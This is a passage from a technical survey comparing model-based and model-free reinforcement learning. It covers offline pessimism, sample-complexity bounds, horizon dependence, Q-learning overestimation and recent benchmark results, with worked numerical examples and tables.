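On 11 of 12 standard robot datasets, MOPO had a higher average score than the same kind of planning without a penalty. On the other, a Hopper dataset that included expert behaviour, MOPO scored 23.7, compared with 56.0 without the penalty and 111.9 for imitating the log, although the unpenalised result varied a lot between runs. MOReL scored 108.7 on the same dataset, so the fault lay in MOPO's version of pessimism rather than in pessimism itself. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) still finds that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the log contains it.

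Pessimism remains common. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as a design principle for offline learning and notes that the resulting policy avoids regions that the data covers poorly, even if their true value is high. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two approaches from 2020 by penalising uncertainty where the model seems usable and ending simulated rollouts elsewhere.

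Even a sensible penalty can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a log of the original game shows that it continued after five of seven stays. Always staying is then worth $11.20 in the model, so an ordinary planner stays. A penalty of $1 per stay lowers this to $8.40, so the planner quits and takes $9. The same log could come from a game where the true chance of continuing is 0.4, in which case the penalty saves the player $2.75, or from one where it is 2/3, in which case the penalty costs the player $1.

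A different approach is to plan for the average over all plausible models and let the agent adapt in the real environment. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* illustrates this with two slot machines. The log covers only one of them, which pays $1 half the time. A large enough penalty makes the agent play that machine forever, while an agent that averages over models tries the other one first. If it spends ten of its 100 plays on this test, it earns about $90 when the untried machine pays 90% of the time and about $46 when it pays 10% of the time, compared with $50 for the agent that never tries it.

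NEUBAY, the long-rollout algorithm described earlier, uses this idea. It roughly matched leading pessimistic methods across 33 datasets and had the best result on seven of them. On the more realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality logs, where good actions are rare and staying close to the data hurts performance most. Its advantage depends on being able to experiment after deployment, and a player who must decide once whether to quit has no chance to experiment.

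## How much data a model needs as the horizon grows

The simulation lemma bounds the planning loss in terms of the model's one-step error. Theorists can also work backwards from an acceptable loss to the number of samples that guarantees it. They usually assume that the agent has a generative model, a simulator that returns an independent sample of the next state for any state-action pair. The agent uses this simulator only as a source of data and plans in its own model, which it estimates by counting how often each next state is returned. Because the agent doesn't have to explore and has the same number of samples for every pair, this setting shows how much data the planning itself requires.

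Suppose an environment has S = 1,000 states, A = 10 actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. The largest possible value is 100, and the agent may lose at most ε = 1.

### Estimating every transition well

The direct approach is to make the whole model accurate. Jamieson's *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model* bounds the L1 error of the estimated next-state distribution for one state-action pair. This error is the largest sum obtainable by giving the error in each of the S next-state probabilities a plus or minus sign and adding them up. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for all 2^S choices of signs at once, which puts log(2^S), a term proportional to S, under the square root in the bound. With N samples of the pair, the L1 error is therefore of order √(S/N), ignoring smaller logarithms.

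By the simulation lemma, an L1 error of about (1−γ)²ε keeps the value error of every policy below ε. This takes about S/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples per pair, or

S²A/((1−γ)⁴ε²)

in total. In the example, the agent needs 10¹¹ samples of each of the 10,000 pairs, which makes 10¹⁵.

### Estimating the effect on one value function

That guarantee covers every policy, but the agent needs only one good one. Jamieson shows that the error in the optimal action values is at most γ/(1−γ) times the largest error in the expected value of the next state, measured with the true optimal value function V*. Because V* doesn't depend on the samples, the proof applies Hoeffding's inequality once per state-action pair instead of 2^S times. Estimating the optimal action values to within ε then takes on the order of SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples, or 10¹² in the example.

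The saving is possible because an estimated average can be accurate even when the estimated distribution is not. Suppose an action leads to each of the 1,000 states with equal probability and the agent tries it 100 times. The estimated distribution gives at least 900 of those states a probability of zero, so its L1 error is at least 1.8 out of a maximum of 2. But if the values of the states have a standard deviation of 1, the estimated average value is typically off by only 0.1.

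However, the planning loss can be up to 2/(1−γ) times the error in the action values, by Singh and Yee's bound, so accurate action values don't guarantee an equally good policy. Allowing for this raises the number of samples to order SA/((1−γ)⁶ε²), which in the example is 10¹⁶, ten times as many as the direct approach needs.

### Using the variance

In *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012) removed one factor of 1/(1−γ) from the number of samples needed to estimate the optimal action values. Hoeffding's inequality allows for a next-state value that varies between 0 and 100 at every step, with a standard deviation of up to 50. The standard deviation cannot be that large at every step, because the variances along a trajectory add up to the variance of the total reward.

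Over 100 undiscounted steps, the total reward lies between 0 and 100, so its variance is at most 2,500. Spread evenly, this is 25 per step, a standard deviation of 5. An uneven spread would make the sum of the standard deviations smaller. Sampling errors are proportional to the standard deviation, so they add up to a tenth of what Hoeffding's inequality allows, and the agent needs a hundredth of the samples. Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account, makes this argument precise and gives

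SA/((1−γ)³ε²),

or 10¹⁰ samples in the example.

Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model Is Minimax Optimal*, extended this rate to the planned policy, without the extra loss from turning values into actions. The optimal values in the estimated model depend on the same samples as its errors, so inequalities that assume independence do not apply directly. For each state s, their proof uses a copy of the estimated model in which s gives a fixed reward at every step and always leads back to itself. The reward is set so that s has a chosen value u, and the samples taken in s have no effect on the copy. If u equals the value of s in the estimated model, every other state also has the same value in both models. The right u still depends on the data, so the proof covers a fine grid of possible values of u, which adds only a logarithmic factor.

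No method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. Azar and colleagues published a lower bound of the same order in 2013, but Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, report gaps in its proof and prove a new lower bound for agents that fix the number of samples per state-action pair in advance. An older bound, which also covers agents that choose each query based on earlier answers, differs from the new one only by a logarithmic factor.

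At this rate the agent takes a million samples per pair. For an action that can lead to any of the 1,000 states with equal probability, the L1 error would be about 0.025. If every pair had an error of that size, the classic simulation lemma would allow a value error of about 125, which is vacuous, and Lobel and Parr's tight version would allow about 56. The actual value error can be far smaller, and the model can still lead to a good plan. This is because random sampling errors shift some probability towards better states and some towards worse ones, and most of this cancels in the average.

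These figures leave out constants and logarithms. With the constant in Zurek and Chen's theorem and a 5% chance of failure, the guarantee requires about 2 × 10¹⁴ samples. The direct approach requires about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ with its own constants, so the proven saving is a factor of seven rather than 100,000. Upper bounds often overstate constants. The growth rate has some experimental support. In *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2020) simulated a two-state problem with effective horizons from 5 to 40 steps. The number of samples needed to reach a given accuracy in 95% of trials grew in line with 1/((1−γ)³ε²).

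### The minimum sample size in early proofs

The first proofs of the optimal rate worked only above a minimum sample size, and so only for small ε. The table applies these results to the example.

| Guarantee for the planned policy | Minimum total samples | In the example | Largest ε covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues, 2013 | S²A/(1−γ)² | 10¹¹ | 0.32 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, 2020 | SA/(1−γ)² | 10⁸ | 10 |
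| Li and colleagues, 2020 | SA/(1−γ) | 10⁶ | 100 |

Before the work of Li and colleagues, an agent with 1,000 samples per state-action pair, or 10⁷ in total, had no optimal guarantee, though nobody had proved that a good plan was impossible with so little data. Li and colleagues extended the guarantee down to about 100 samples per pair, below which no method can reliably do better than guessing in the worst case.

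The proof expands the value error into a series and bounds each term separately, because the cruder bounds in earlier proofs fail when samples are few. It also has to separate the planned policy, not just its values, from the data. This is difficult when two policies are almost tied, because a tiny change in the model can change which one the planner chooses. The algorithm therefore adds a very small random amount to each reward before planning, so that one policy is clearly the best.

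Zurek and Chen show that this step is unnecessary. Their proof covers ordinary certainty equivalence for every ε up to 1/(1−γ), and their upper and lower bounds differ only by a constant factor. The proof replaces the grid of values for u with two endpoints. The amount by which u fails to satisfy the Bellman equation always increases with u, so the amount at the right u lies between the amounts at the endpoints. The guarantee also holds when the planner solves the estimated model only approximately. In the example, with a million samples per pair, the planned policy's value in that model can be up to 0.0001 below the best.

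### When the agent can recover quickly

The worst-case rate overestimates the data needed when mistakes have short-lived effects. Zurek and Chen prove that the value variation κ, the largest difference in optimal value between two states, can replace one factor of 1/(1−γ). If κ is 10 in the example, the leading term falls from 10¹⁰ to 10⁹ samples.

When performance is judged by the average reward per step, the evaluation horizon is infinite, but the agent needs only a finite amount of data. Let D be the largest expected number of steps the agent needs to travel between any two states by the quickest route. Planning in the estimated model without discounting takes on the order of SAD/ε² samples, where ε is now the acceptable loss per step.

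Planning with a suitable discount factor can improve this guarantee by replacing D with a smaller quantity, B, which is an upper limit on how much total reward a better starting state can add in the long run. Any advantage lasts only until an agent in the worse state catches up, so B can be small even when some states are hard to reach. The recommended effective horizon is √(nB/log(8SA/δ)), where n is the number of samples per pair and δ is the chance of failure. With n = 10,000, B = 10 and δ = 0.05, this is about 84 steps, and quadrupling the data doubles the horizon. The 2015 bound on shallow planning had the same growth rate. The constant in the new proof is so large that the guarantee is vacuous below about 92 million samples per pair. The designer also has to know B in advance.

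### Are long horizons intrinsically harder?

Much of the factor 1/(1−γ)³ comes from the choice of units. If ε is redefined as the acceptable loss divided by the largest possible value, two of the three powers cancel. If the data are also counted in batches of 1/(1−γ) transitions, the third cancels too, leaving SA/ε² batches. In the example, a loss of 1% takes 10⁸ batches of 100 transitions.

Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal noted in *Open Problem* (2018) that the known bounds depended on the horizon only at a "superficial level", although people find long-horizon problems hard. They suspected that technical assumptions were hiding the difficulty. One was that no single reward exceeds 1/H in an episode of H steps, which excludes tasks with one large reward at the end. Another was that ε is below about 1/H, but Wang, Du and colleagues note in *Is Long Horizon RL More Difficult Than Short Horizon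 RL?* (2020) that a designer with a long task usually cares more about larger values.

Jiang and Agarwal therefore required only that the rewards in each episode be non-negative and add up to at most 1. They also considered an agent that has to play whole episodes and can't query any state-action pair it chooses. They conjectured that, in the worst case, finding a policy within ε of the optimum takes at least on the order of SAH/ε² episodes. A contextual bandit, the same kind of problem with a single step, takes about SA/ε². If the conjecture were true, a task with ten times as many steps could need ten times as many episodes, even though each episode supplies ten times as many transitions.

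Wang and colleagues refuted the conjecture that the number of episodes needed must grow polynomially with the horizon H. Their algorithm needs a number that grows only polynomially with log H. It first lists the optimal policies of all MDPs whose probabilities and rewards are multiples of some small number. One of these policies must be nearly optimal in the true environment, and the logarithm of the number of policies grows only with log H. The algorithm then evaluates all the policies from recorded data, without running each one. For a given policy, it starts in the initial state, looks up the first unused recorded outcome of the policy's action there, moves to the next state in that record and repeats. Each outcome is a real sample from the environment, so the simulated episode has the same distribution as a real one.

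If the records run out too often, the algorithm runs the policy in the environment. This happens only when the policy visits some pair more often than all the policies run before it, which limits the number of real episodes. Enumerating the policies takes exponential time, though, so the result concerns only the amount of data needed.

*Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2020) gives an efficient algorithm that also needs far less data. It estimates a model from counts and adds a bonus to the value of actions it has seldom tried. The bonus depends on the variance of the next state's value, much as in the proof for the generative model.

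Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, removed the remaining log H while keeping the best possible leading term. The logarithm had come from checking each estimated transition against H value functions, one for each number of steps left. A state's value can only fall as steps run out, so if the proof rounds values to multiples of 0.01, the rounded value can change at most 100 times, however long the episode is. Plain rounding adds too much variance, so the proof treats values near the average separately.

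For 1,000 states, 10 actions and an ε of 0.1, the leading terms are as follows.

| Result | Order of episodes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for one-step problems | SA/ε² | 10⁶ |
| Conjectured lower bound | SAH/ε² | 10⁶ × H |
| Wang and colleagues, times powers of log H | S⁵A⁴/ε³ | 10²² |
| Zhang and colleagues, times powers of log H | SA/ε² + S²A/ε | 10⁸ |
| Zhou and colleagues, no dependence on H | SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε | 10²⁸ |

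The first refutation beats the conjectured bound only for episodes longer than about 10¹⁶ steps, while the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues beats it for episodes longer than about 100 steps, ignoring logarithms. For any realistic horizon, their guarantee is also much better than the guarantee that doesn't include log H. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the large second term is necessary. If it can be removed, long-horizon problems with a table of states need no more episodes than one-step problems, up to logarithms in the other quantities.

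### Models fitted by maximum likelihood

These algorithms keep a count for every state-action pair, which is impossible in large state spaces. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* covers general models fitted by maximum likelihood. It assumes that an episode's total reward lies between 0 and 1, that the true model is among the candidates, and that the transition probabilities are the same at every step (time-homogeneous dynamics).

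The agent keeps every candidate model that explains the data nearly as well as the best one. When it can explore, it follows the policy with the highest value in any of these models. When it has only a fixed log, it chooses the policy whose lowest value across them is highest. For a log of K episodes and M candidate models, the loss relative to any comparison policy is then of order

√(C × Var × log(M/δ)/K) + C × log(M/δ)/K,

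where Var is the variance of the comparison policy's total reward and C measures how well the log covers that policy. H does not appear at all. With 10,000 episodes, a million models, C = 4, δ = 0.05 and the largest possible variance of 1/4, the loss is about 0.05, ignoring constants. If the environment and the rewards are deterministic, the first term vanishes and the loss is about 0.007.

The bounds still contain log H when there are infinitely many candidate models or when the agent explores. The algorithms are also computationally intractable, because they have to optimise over all plausible models at once. The coverage condition is demanding too. For a table of states, the paper guarantees that C is at most 2/ρ if the logging policy visits each state-action pair with probability at least ρ at every step. With 10,000 pairs, ρ is at most 0.0001, so this upper bound on C is at least 20,000.

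### Why this doesn't contradict the simulation lemma

The simulation lemma holds the one-step error fixed as the horizon grows. In the horizon-free results, that error shrinks, because the number of episodes is fixed and longer episodes provide more data.

Suppose episodes become 100 times longer. With time-homogeneous dynamics, the agent gets 100 times as many samples of the same transitions, which reduces the one-step error by a factor of ten. But errors can occur at 100 times as many steps, so the lemma's bound, as a share of the largest possible value, still becomes ten times larger. A decrease in variance offsets this growth. Because the total reward still lies between 0 and 1, the typical standard deviation of the next state's value at each step falls by a factor of ten, and so does the effect of a given one-step error.

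The worst case for the lemma was a rewarding state that the agent never leaves, but that the model gives it a small probability of leaving at each step. If that probability is 1%, the model predicts a departure in 63% of 100-step episodes. If it is 0.01%, the error matters only over about 10,000 steps, and the model predicts a departure in 63% of episodes of that length. In both cases, a few real episodes without a departure are enough to expose the error.

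This argument fails if the dynamics change from step to step. The agent then has to learn H separate sets of transition probabilities, and a longer episode adds no samples of the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues note that an extra factor of H in the number of episodes is then unavoidable. Even when the dynamics are the same at every step, a longer horizon requires more data if we count transitions rather than episodes. In the example, with a generative model, keeping the loss below 10% of the largest possible value takes on the order of 10⁸ transitions when γ is 0.99 and 10⁹ when γ is 0.999.

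## When model-based methods beat model-free ones

When data comes from a generative model, planning in a model estimated from counts uses about as few samples as any method can, though a model-free method might do just as well. The two approaches can be compared by how much real experience they need, how well they finally perform, how much computation they take, and how easily they adapt when the rewards change, but the proved gaps between them mostly concern data. Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, report a rule of thumb among practitioners that model-free methods need more data but perform better in the end, because their policies aren't distorted by model errors.

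### Why plain Q-learning needs more data

In the earlier example with 1,000 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.99, estimating the optimal action values to within 1 takes on the order of 10¹⁰ samples with a model. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, proved that Q-learning can do it with a number of order

SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²),

which is 10¹² here. They also constructed a problem with four states and two actions in which plain Q-learning cannot avoid the fourth power of the effective horizon, where the best possible rate has the third.

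The extra factor comes from overestimation. Each update uses the highest estimate at the next state. When the estimates are noisy, the highest one is too high on average, and this error feeds into later updates. Smaller update steps reduce the noise. In the example, the step has to be about one millionth, so each estimate is roughly an average over the last million samples.

The model-based method needs a million samples per state-action pair. It can reuse them in every step of the Bellman calculation, whereas Q-learning uses each sample only once. In Q-learning, information about later rewards therefore takes about a hundred rounds of averaging over new samples to reach earlier states, which is why it needs 100 times as many samples.

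When each state has only one action, there is no maximum to cause overestimation, and Li and colleagues proved that plain temporal-difference learning achieves the optimal rate. With several actions, a variant called variance-reduced Q-learning also achieves it. The gap is therefore a weakness of plain Q-learning, not of model-free learning in general.

### Linear control

Tu and Recht compared model-based and model-free methods in linear control with quadratic costs. Suppose ten numbers describe the state. Under a fixed linear policy, a model of how the state changes has 100 coefficients, while the value function has only 55. But each transition supplies ten numbers for fitting the model, one for each component of the next state, and only one cost for fitting the value function. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attribute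 most of the gap between the two methods in linear control to this difference in data per transition.

For a family of such systems, Tu and Recht proved that after T steps the squared error of the model-based value estimate is at most of order n²/T. For least-squares temporal-difference learning, a standard model-free method, it is at least of order n³/T. When n is 10, the model-free method needs about ten times as much data to reach the same error, ignoring constants.

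They also compared certainty equivalence with policy gradient, which tries random variations of a policy and shifts it towards those with lower costs. Policy gradient usually subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the expected cost, to reduce noise. The table gives the excess cost after N episodes of T steps, with the ratios calculated for n = 10, d = 5 and T = 100.

| Method | Order of excess cost | Relative to model-based |
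|---|---|---|
| Model-based | nd/N | 1 |
| Policy gradient, best baseline | nd²/N | 5 |
| Policy gradient, value-function baseline | Tn²d/N | 1,000 |
| Policy gradient, almost no baseline | T²n³d/N | 1,000,000 |

The choice of baseline therefore matters far more than the choice between model-based and model-free methods. With a single input, the gap between the model-based method and policy gradient with the best baseline disappears. In practice the gap would probably be larger than in the table, because Tu and Recht gave policy gradient exact baselines, which an agent would have to estimate.

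No method can improve on the order nd/N for these systems. However, the systems are very simple. The objective does not penalize inputs, the best policy cancels the predictable part of the next state, and the dynamics are linear, so the model has no approximation error. The results also apply only in the limit of many episodes.

### An exponential gap in factored problems

In a factored MDP, a state consists of several variables, each of which depends on only a few variables at the previous step. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) constructs one that works like a combination lock. Suppose the lock has 20 switches. The agent sets each one up or down in turn, and the lock then marks every switch that is wrong. The reward is 1 if there are no marks and 0 otherwise.

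An agent that knows how such locks work, but not the combination, can read the combination from the marks after one attempt and open the lock on the second. Another agent sees only the values that its candidate value functions assign to each state. All the candidates assign 0 to every final state with a mark, so this agent cannot distinguish one wrong switch from twenty and has to try about a million combinations one at a time.

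For the proof, Sun and colleagues compare this lock with a second one that shows only whether the whole combination is right. Any method needs exponentially many attempts on the second lock. An agent that sees only candidate values cannot distinguish the two locks, so it also needs exponentially many attempts on the first. Their model-based algorithm needs a number of attempts polynomial in the horizon on the first lock.

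The result depends heavily on defining a model-free agent as one that has access to states only through candidate values or policies. A Q-learning network that receives the marks as input could use them if its set of candidate functions were rich enough, and Sun and colleagues show that a larger set can avoid the need for exponentially many samples. The model-based agent is also given more information. Its candidates must include the true model, a stronger requirement than including the true optimal value function, and it is told which variables affect which. Its advantage is only in the amount of data it needs, since planning in a factored MDP can be computationally intractable even when the model is known.

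### How errors build up during value learning

Approximate value iteration, the method used for Tetris earlier, makes a new fitting error in each round. Many model-free methods work similarly. If the error is at most ε in every state, the resulting policy can lose up to 2γε/(1−γ)². *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) proves that this bound is tight.

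Their example is equivalent to a long row of rooms. The agent can move one room towards the first without penalty, or stay and receive a penalty. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the penalty approaches 1.98 in distant rooms. Moving is always better, but fitting errors build up over many rounds until staying looks exactly as good as moving in one distant room. If the agent chooses to stay there, it stays forever and loses almost 198. One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the build-up of errors over rounds, and the other from repeating the same mistake at every step.

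Jiang contrasts approximate value iteration with planning in a learned model, where the loss grows only linearly with the horizon for a given one-step error. If the error in the predicted reward plus discounted next value is at most 0.01 for the two policies being compared, the simulation lemma limits the loss to 2. Solving a model exactly also gives the resulting policy's value in that model, whereas the values produced by approximate value iteration may not be those of any policy.

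This gap isn't inherent in model-free learning either. Scherrer and Lesner show that an agent can keep the policies from all rounds and follow them in turn, from the latest back to the earliest. Each policy makes its mistake in a different room, so the agent incurs the penalty only once. The bound on the loss falls from 198 to 1.98, but the agent has to store every policy. Conversely, a planner that solves a large learned model by approximate value iteration can reintroduce the second factor.

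### Simple dynamics with complicated values

More data cannot help a network that is too small to represent the function it must learn. Dong and colleagues constructed problems whose dynamics are easy to represent but whose optimal policy is not.

In their example, the state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. One action drops the first digit after the point and shifts the others one place left. The other action does the same and then adds 2⁻ᴴ, where H is the effective horizon. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the first digit is 1, and a small penalty whenever it takes the second action.

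When H is 4, the first action takes 0.01100 to 0.1100 and the second takes it to 0.1101. The extra 1 becomes the first digit and earns its reward four steps after the action. The best policy uses the second action exactly when the fifth digit is 0. A graph of either action's dynamics needs at most three straight lines, but the fifth digit changes so often that the policy divides the states into 32 intervals. With an effective horizon of 20, there are about two million intervals.

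Dong and colleagues proved that any policy achieving at least 92% of the optimal value needs a number of intervals that grows exponentially with the horizon. Each step that the agent plans ahead in the model halves the number of pieces needed in the value function at the end of the plan.

To see whether this happens without careful design, they generated 1,000 random problems with at most four lines per action and a horizon of ten. In 8.6% of them, the optimal policy had more than 100 pieces. With a generator designed to produce more fluctuation, 68.7% of optimal policies had more than 1,000 pieces. On one such problem, the model-free algorithm DQN failed to find a near-optimal policy even with 16,384 hidden neurons and a million trajectories. MBPO also failed, because it uses its model to train a policy network, which has the same limit. Adding three steps of planning to DQN's value function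 gave nearly optimal results, so the advantage comes from planning when choosing an action and does not extend to every method with a model.

It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Dong and colleagues did not find a realistic environment where the optimal values were too complex for even a large network to represent. In several robot tasks, planning helped agents learn from less data but did not improve their final performance.

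A value function can also be simpler than a model. Suppose a robot controls the heating in a room with a television. A warm room earns 1 per step and a cold room earns nothing, and the heating determines whether the room is warm at the next step. With γ = 0.9, a warm room is worth 10 and a cold one 9, whatever is on television. The value function therefore has only two values, but a model that predicts the robot's camera image also has to predict the television programme. If one pixel in a thousand shows the thermometer, a loss that treats all pixels equally gives 99.9% of its weight to irrelevant ones.

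Value-aware losses and latent models are meant to avoid this waste, but they have the difficulties described earlier. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), model-based reinforcement learning algorithms usually estimate only what is useful for the objective, not a full model.

### Stored experience as a model

Many model-free agents keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that they repeatedly sample for training. The buffer lets an agent improve its policy through more computation, without new experience, and this ability is the main reason to learn a model. Replay also blurs the distinction between model-free and model-based methods, because the definition in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* requires a model-free algorithm's memory to stay small however many samples it collects, which rules out an unlimited buffer.

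van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, make a simple argument for replay. Suppose a model reproduces every stored transition perfectly, and the agent uses it only to repeat those transitions. The resulting updates are then the same as with replay. An imperfect model used in this way should not be expected to do better.

It can even make learning unstable. Suppose an agent estimates the values of two states as w and 2w, all rewards are zero, and γ is 0.99. The correct w is 0. If both states are equally likely to come next, the discounted average of the next value is 1.485w. This is above the estimate for the first state and below the estimate for the second, so updates in the first state push w away from zero and updates in the second pull it back. If more than 68% of the updates are in the first state, w grows without limit.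 In van Hasselt and colleagues' analysis of linear value estimates under a fixed policy, uniform replay of complete episodes avoids this because the stored states match the stored transitions, but they may not match a model's transitions.

They tested the argument on 26 Atari games against SimPLe, which trains its policy entirely on data from a learned model. SimPLe had looked much more data-efficient than Rainbow, a version of DQN with replay, but Rainbow's settings were meant for 50 million steps of experience. After a few settings were adjusted, Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score at 70,000 steps and was about 25% ahead at 100,000, or roughly two hours of play. Rainbow scored higher than SimPLe on 17 of the 26 games and used 3.2 million replayed transitions, compared with SimPLe's 15.2 million simulated ones.

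This argument is limited because a buffer contains no outcomes for actions the agent has not tried. MAD-TD, described earlier, therefore adds model predictions for the current policy's actions. Van Hasselt and colleagues also expect models to help an agent plan forward from its current state, which is rarely in the buffer. In a small maze, deeper forward planning sped up learning.

They also suggest a less common use, predicting backwards from a stored state to the states that might have preceded it. If the prediction is wrong, the agent updates the value of a state that may not exist, which does less harm than updating a real state from a false outcome. In the maze, backward predictions led to faster learning than forward ones.

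### Scores from current systems

No single method wins every recent comparison. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) uses strong baselines, including TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 (the version of Dreamer published in *Nature* in 2025). It describes two methods as close to the state of the art: TD7, which does not search in a model, for simulated walking and running robots with a million steps of experience, and TD-MPC2 for robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite with 500,000 steps.

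*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) directly compares methods with and without search on more than 50 control tasks, with a million steps and ten training runs per task. SimbaV2 is model-free. MR.Q learns to predict rewards and next latent states, but only to obtain a useful representation for its value function, and it never simulates or searches. TD-MPC2 and BMPC search three steps ahead in a latent model. MRS.Q, the paper's new method, adds search to MR.Q.

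| Method | Gym | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimbaV2 | 1.44 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| MR.Q | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with plain search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| BMPC | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

A Gym score of 1 matches TD3, an older model-free algorithm. The other columns show returns divided by 1,000. MRS.Q has the highest score on three of the four benchmarks, but its 95% confidence intervals overlap MR.Q's on Gym and TD-MPC2's on HumanoidBench without hands. Its lead is clear only on the tasks with hands, where the next best method, another extension of TD-MPC2, scored 0.44.

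Learning a representation by prediction seems to account for some of the benefit of a model. MR.Q, which learns its representation this way, is about equal to SimbaV2 on the first two benchmarks and well ahead on the humanoid tasks. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the representation.

Plain search made MR.Q perform worse on nearly every task tested, although MR.Q's model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's. The same search helped TD-MPC2 on 11 of 12 DeepMind Control tasks but hurt it on four of five Gym tasks. The cause appears to be a mismatch between search and value learning. The agent collects data with actions chosen by search, but trains its value function to evaluate the actions of a separate policy network. Those actions may be missing from the data, which leads to overestimated values, and search then tends to select the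 overestimated actions.

MRS.Q therefore trains ten value functions and always uses the lowest estimate. With only two, its score fell by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on the humanoid tasks with hands.

Search can also fail even with a perfect model and perfect values. Chang and colleagues describe a chain in which one of ten actions leads onwards and the rest lead to a dead end. If a planner tries 1,000 random action sequences, it has a 63% chance of finding the right one when it looks three steps ahead, but only about a one-in-ten-million chance when it looks ten steps ahead. An agent that chose the action with the highest value would always choose correctly.

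Rawat is more favourable, writing that model-based methods outperform model-free ones when experience is scarce or expensive, and cites PlaNet, Dreamer, MuZero, MBPO and TD-MPC2. Chang and colleagues write that model-based methods have often struggled to do meaningfully better. They can both be right if they have different baselines in mind, since the Atari study showed that a model-free method tuned for plentiful data is a weak baseline when data are scarce.

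### Computation and new rewards

Model-free methods usually need less computation, because drawing a transition from a buffer takes less work than generating one with a large network, and a policy network can choose an action without search. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) lists lower computational requirements among the reasons model-free algorithms became the foundation of deep reinforcement learning. MRS.Q needs substantially more computation than MR.Q because it uses search and ten value functions. Using search to train the value function as well would remove the mismatch, but at the usual settings it would require 256 searches per update. A parametric model can save memory, however, because its size stays fixed while a buffer grows with every stored transition.

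The case for models is strongest in principle when rewards change, because the agent can replan immediately, as in the stay-or-quit game. The experimental support is weaker: Rawat reports that the latent states of Dreamer-style models and TD-MPC2 transfer between tasks in the same collection, which is not quite the same as planning for a new reward without further learning.

The advantage also depends on how the designer trained the model. Leaving out detail that is irrelevant to one reward saves capacity, but another reward may depend on that detail. A value-aware model of the heated room could ignore the television. It would then be useless if the robot's next job were to report the programme, while a model that predicted the whole image might still be useful.

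### Conditions that favour each approach

| Situation | Better choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observations contain much more information than rewards, and the model can represent the dynamics | Model-based | Linear control; the combination lock |
| Long horizon and a small table of states | Model-based, or variance-reduced Q-learning | Li and colleagues |
| Simple dynamics, a complicated best policy and time to plan before acting | Planning at the moment of decision | Dong and colleagues |
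| Complicated observations, simple values and a fixed reward | Model-free | The heated room |
| The model would only imitate stored transitions | Replay | Van Hasselt and colleagues |
| Little computation available for each decision | Model-free, or a model used only for representation | SimbaV2 and MR.Q |
| Search during data collection | Model-based, with protection against overestimated values | MRS.Q |
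| Rewards likely to change | A model that predicts states, not only values | The stay-or-quit game; little experimental evidence |
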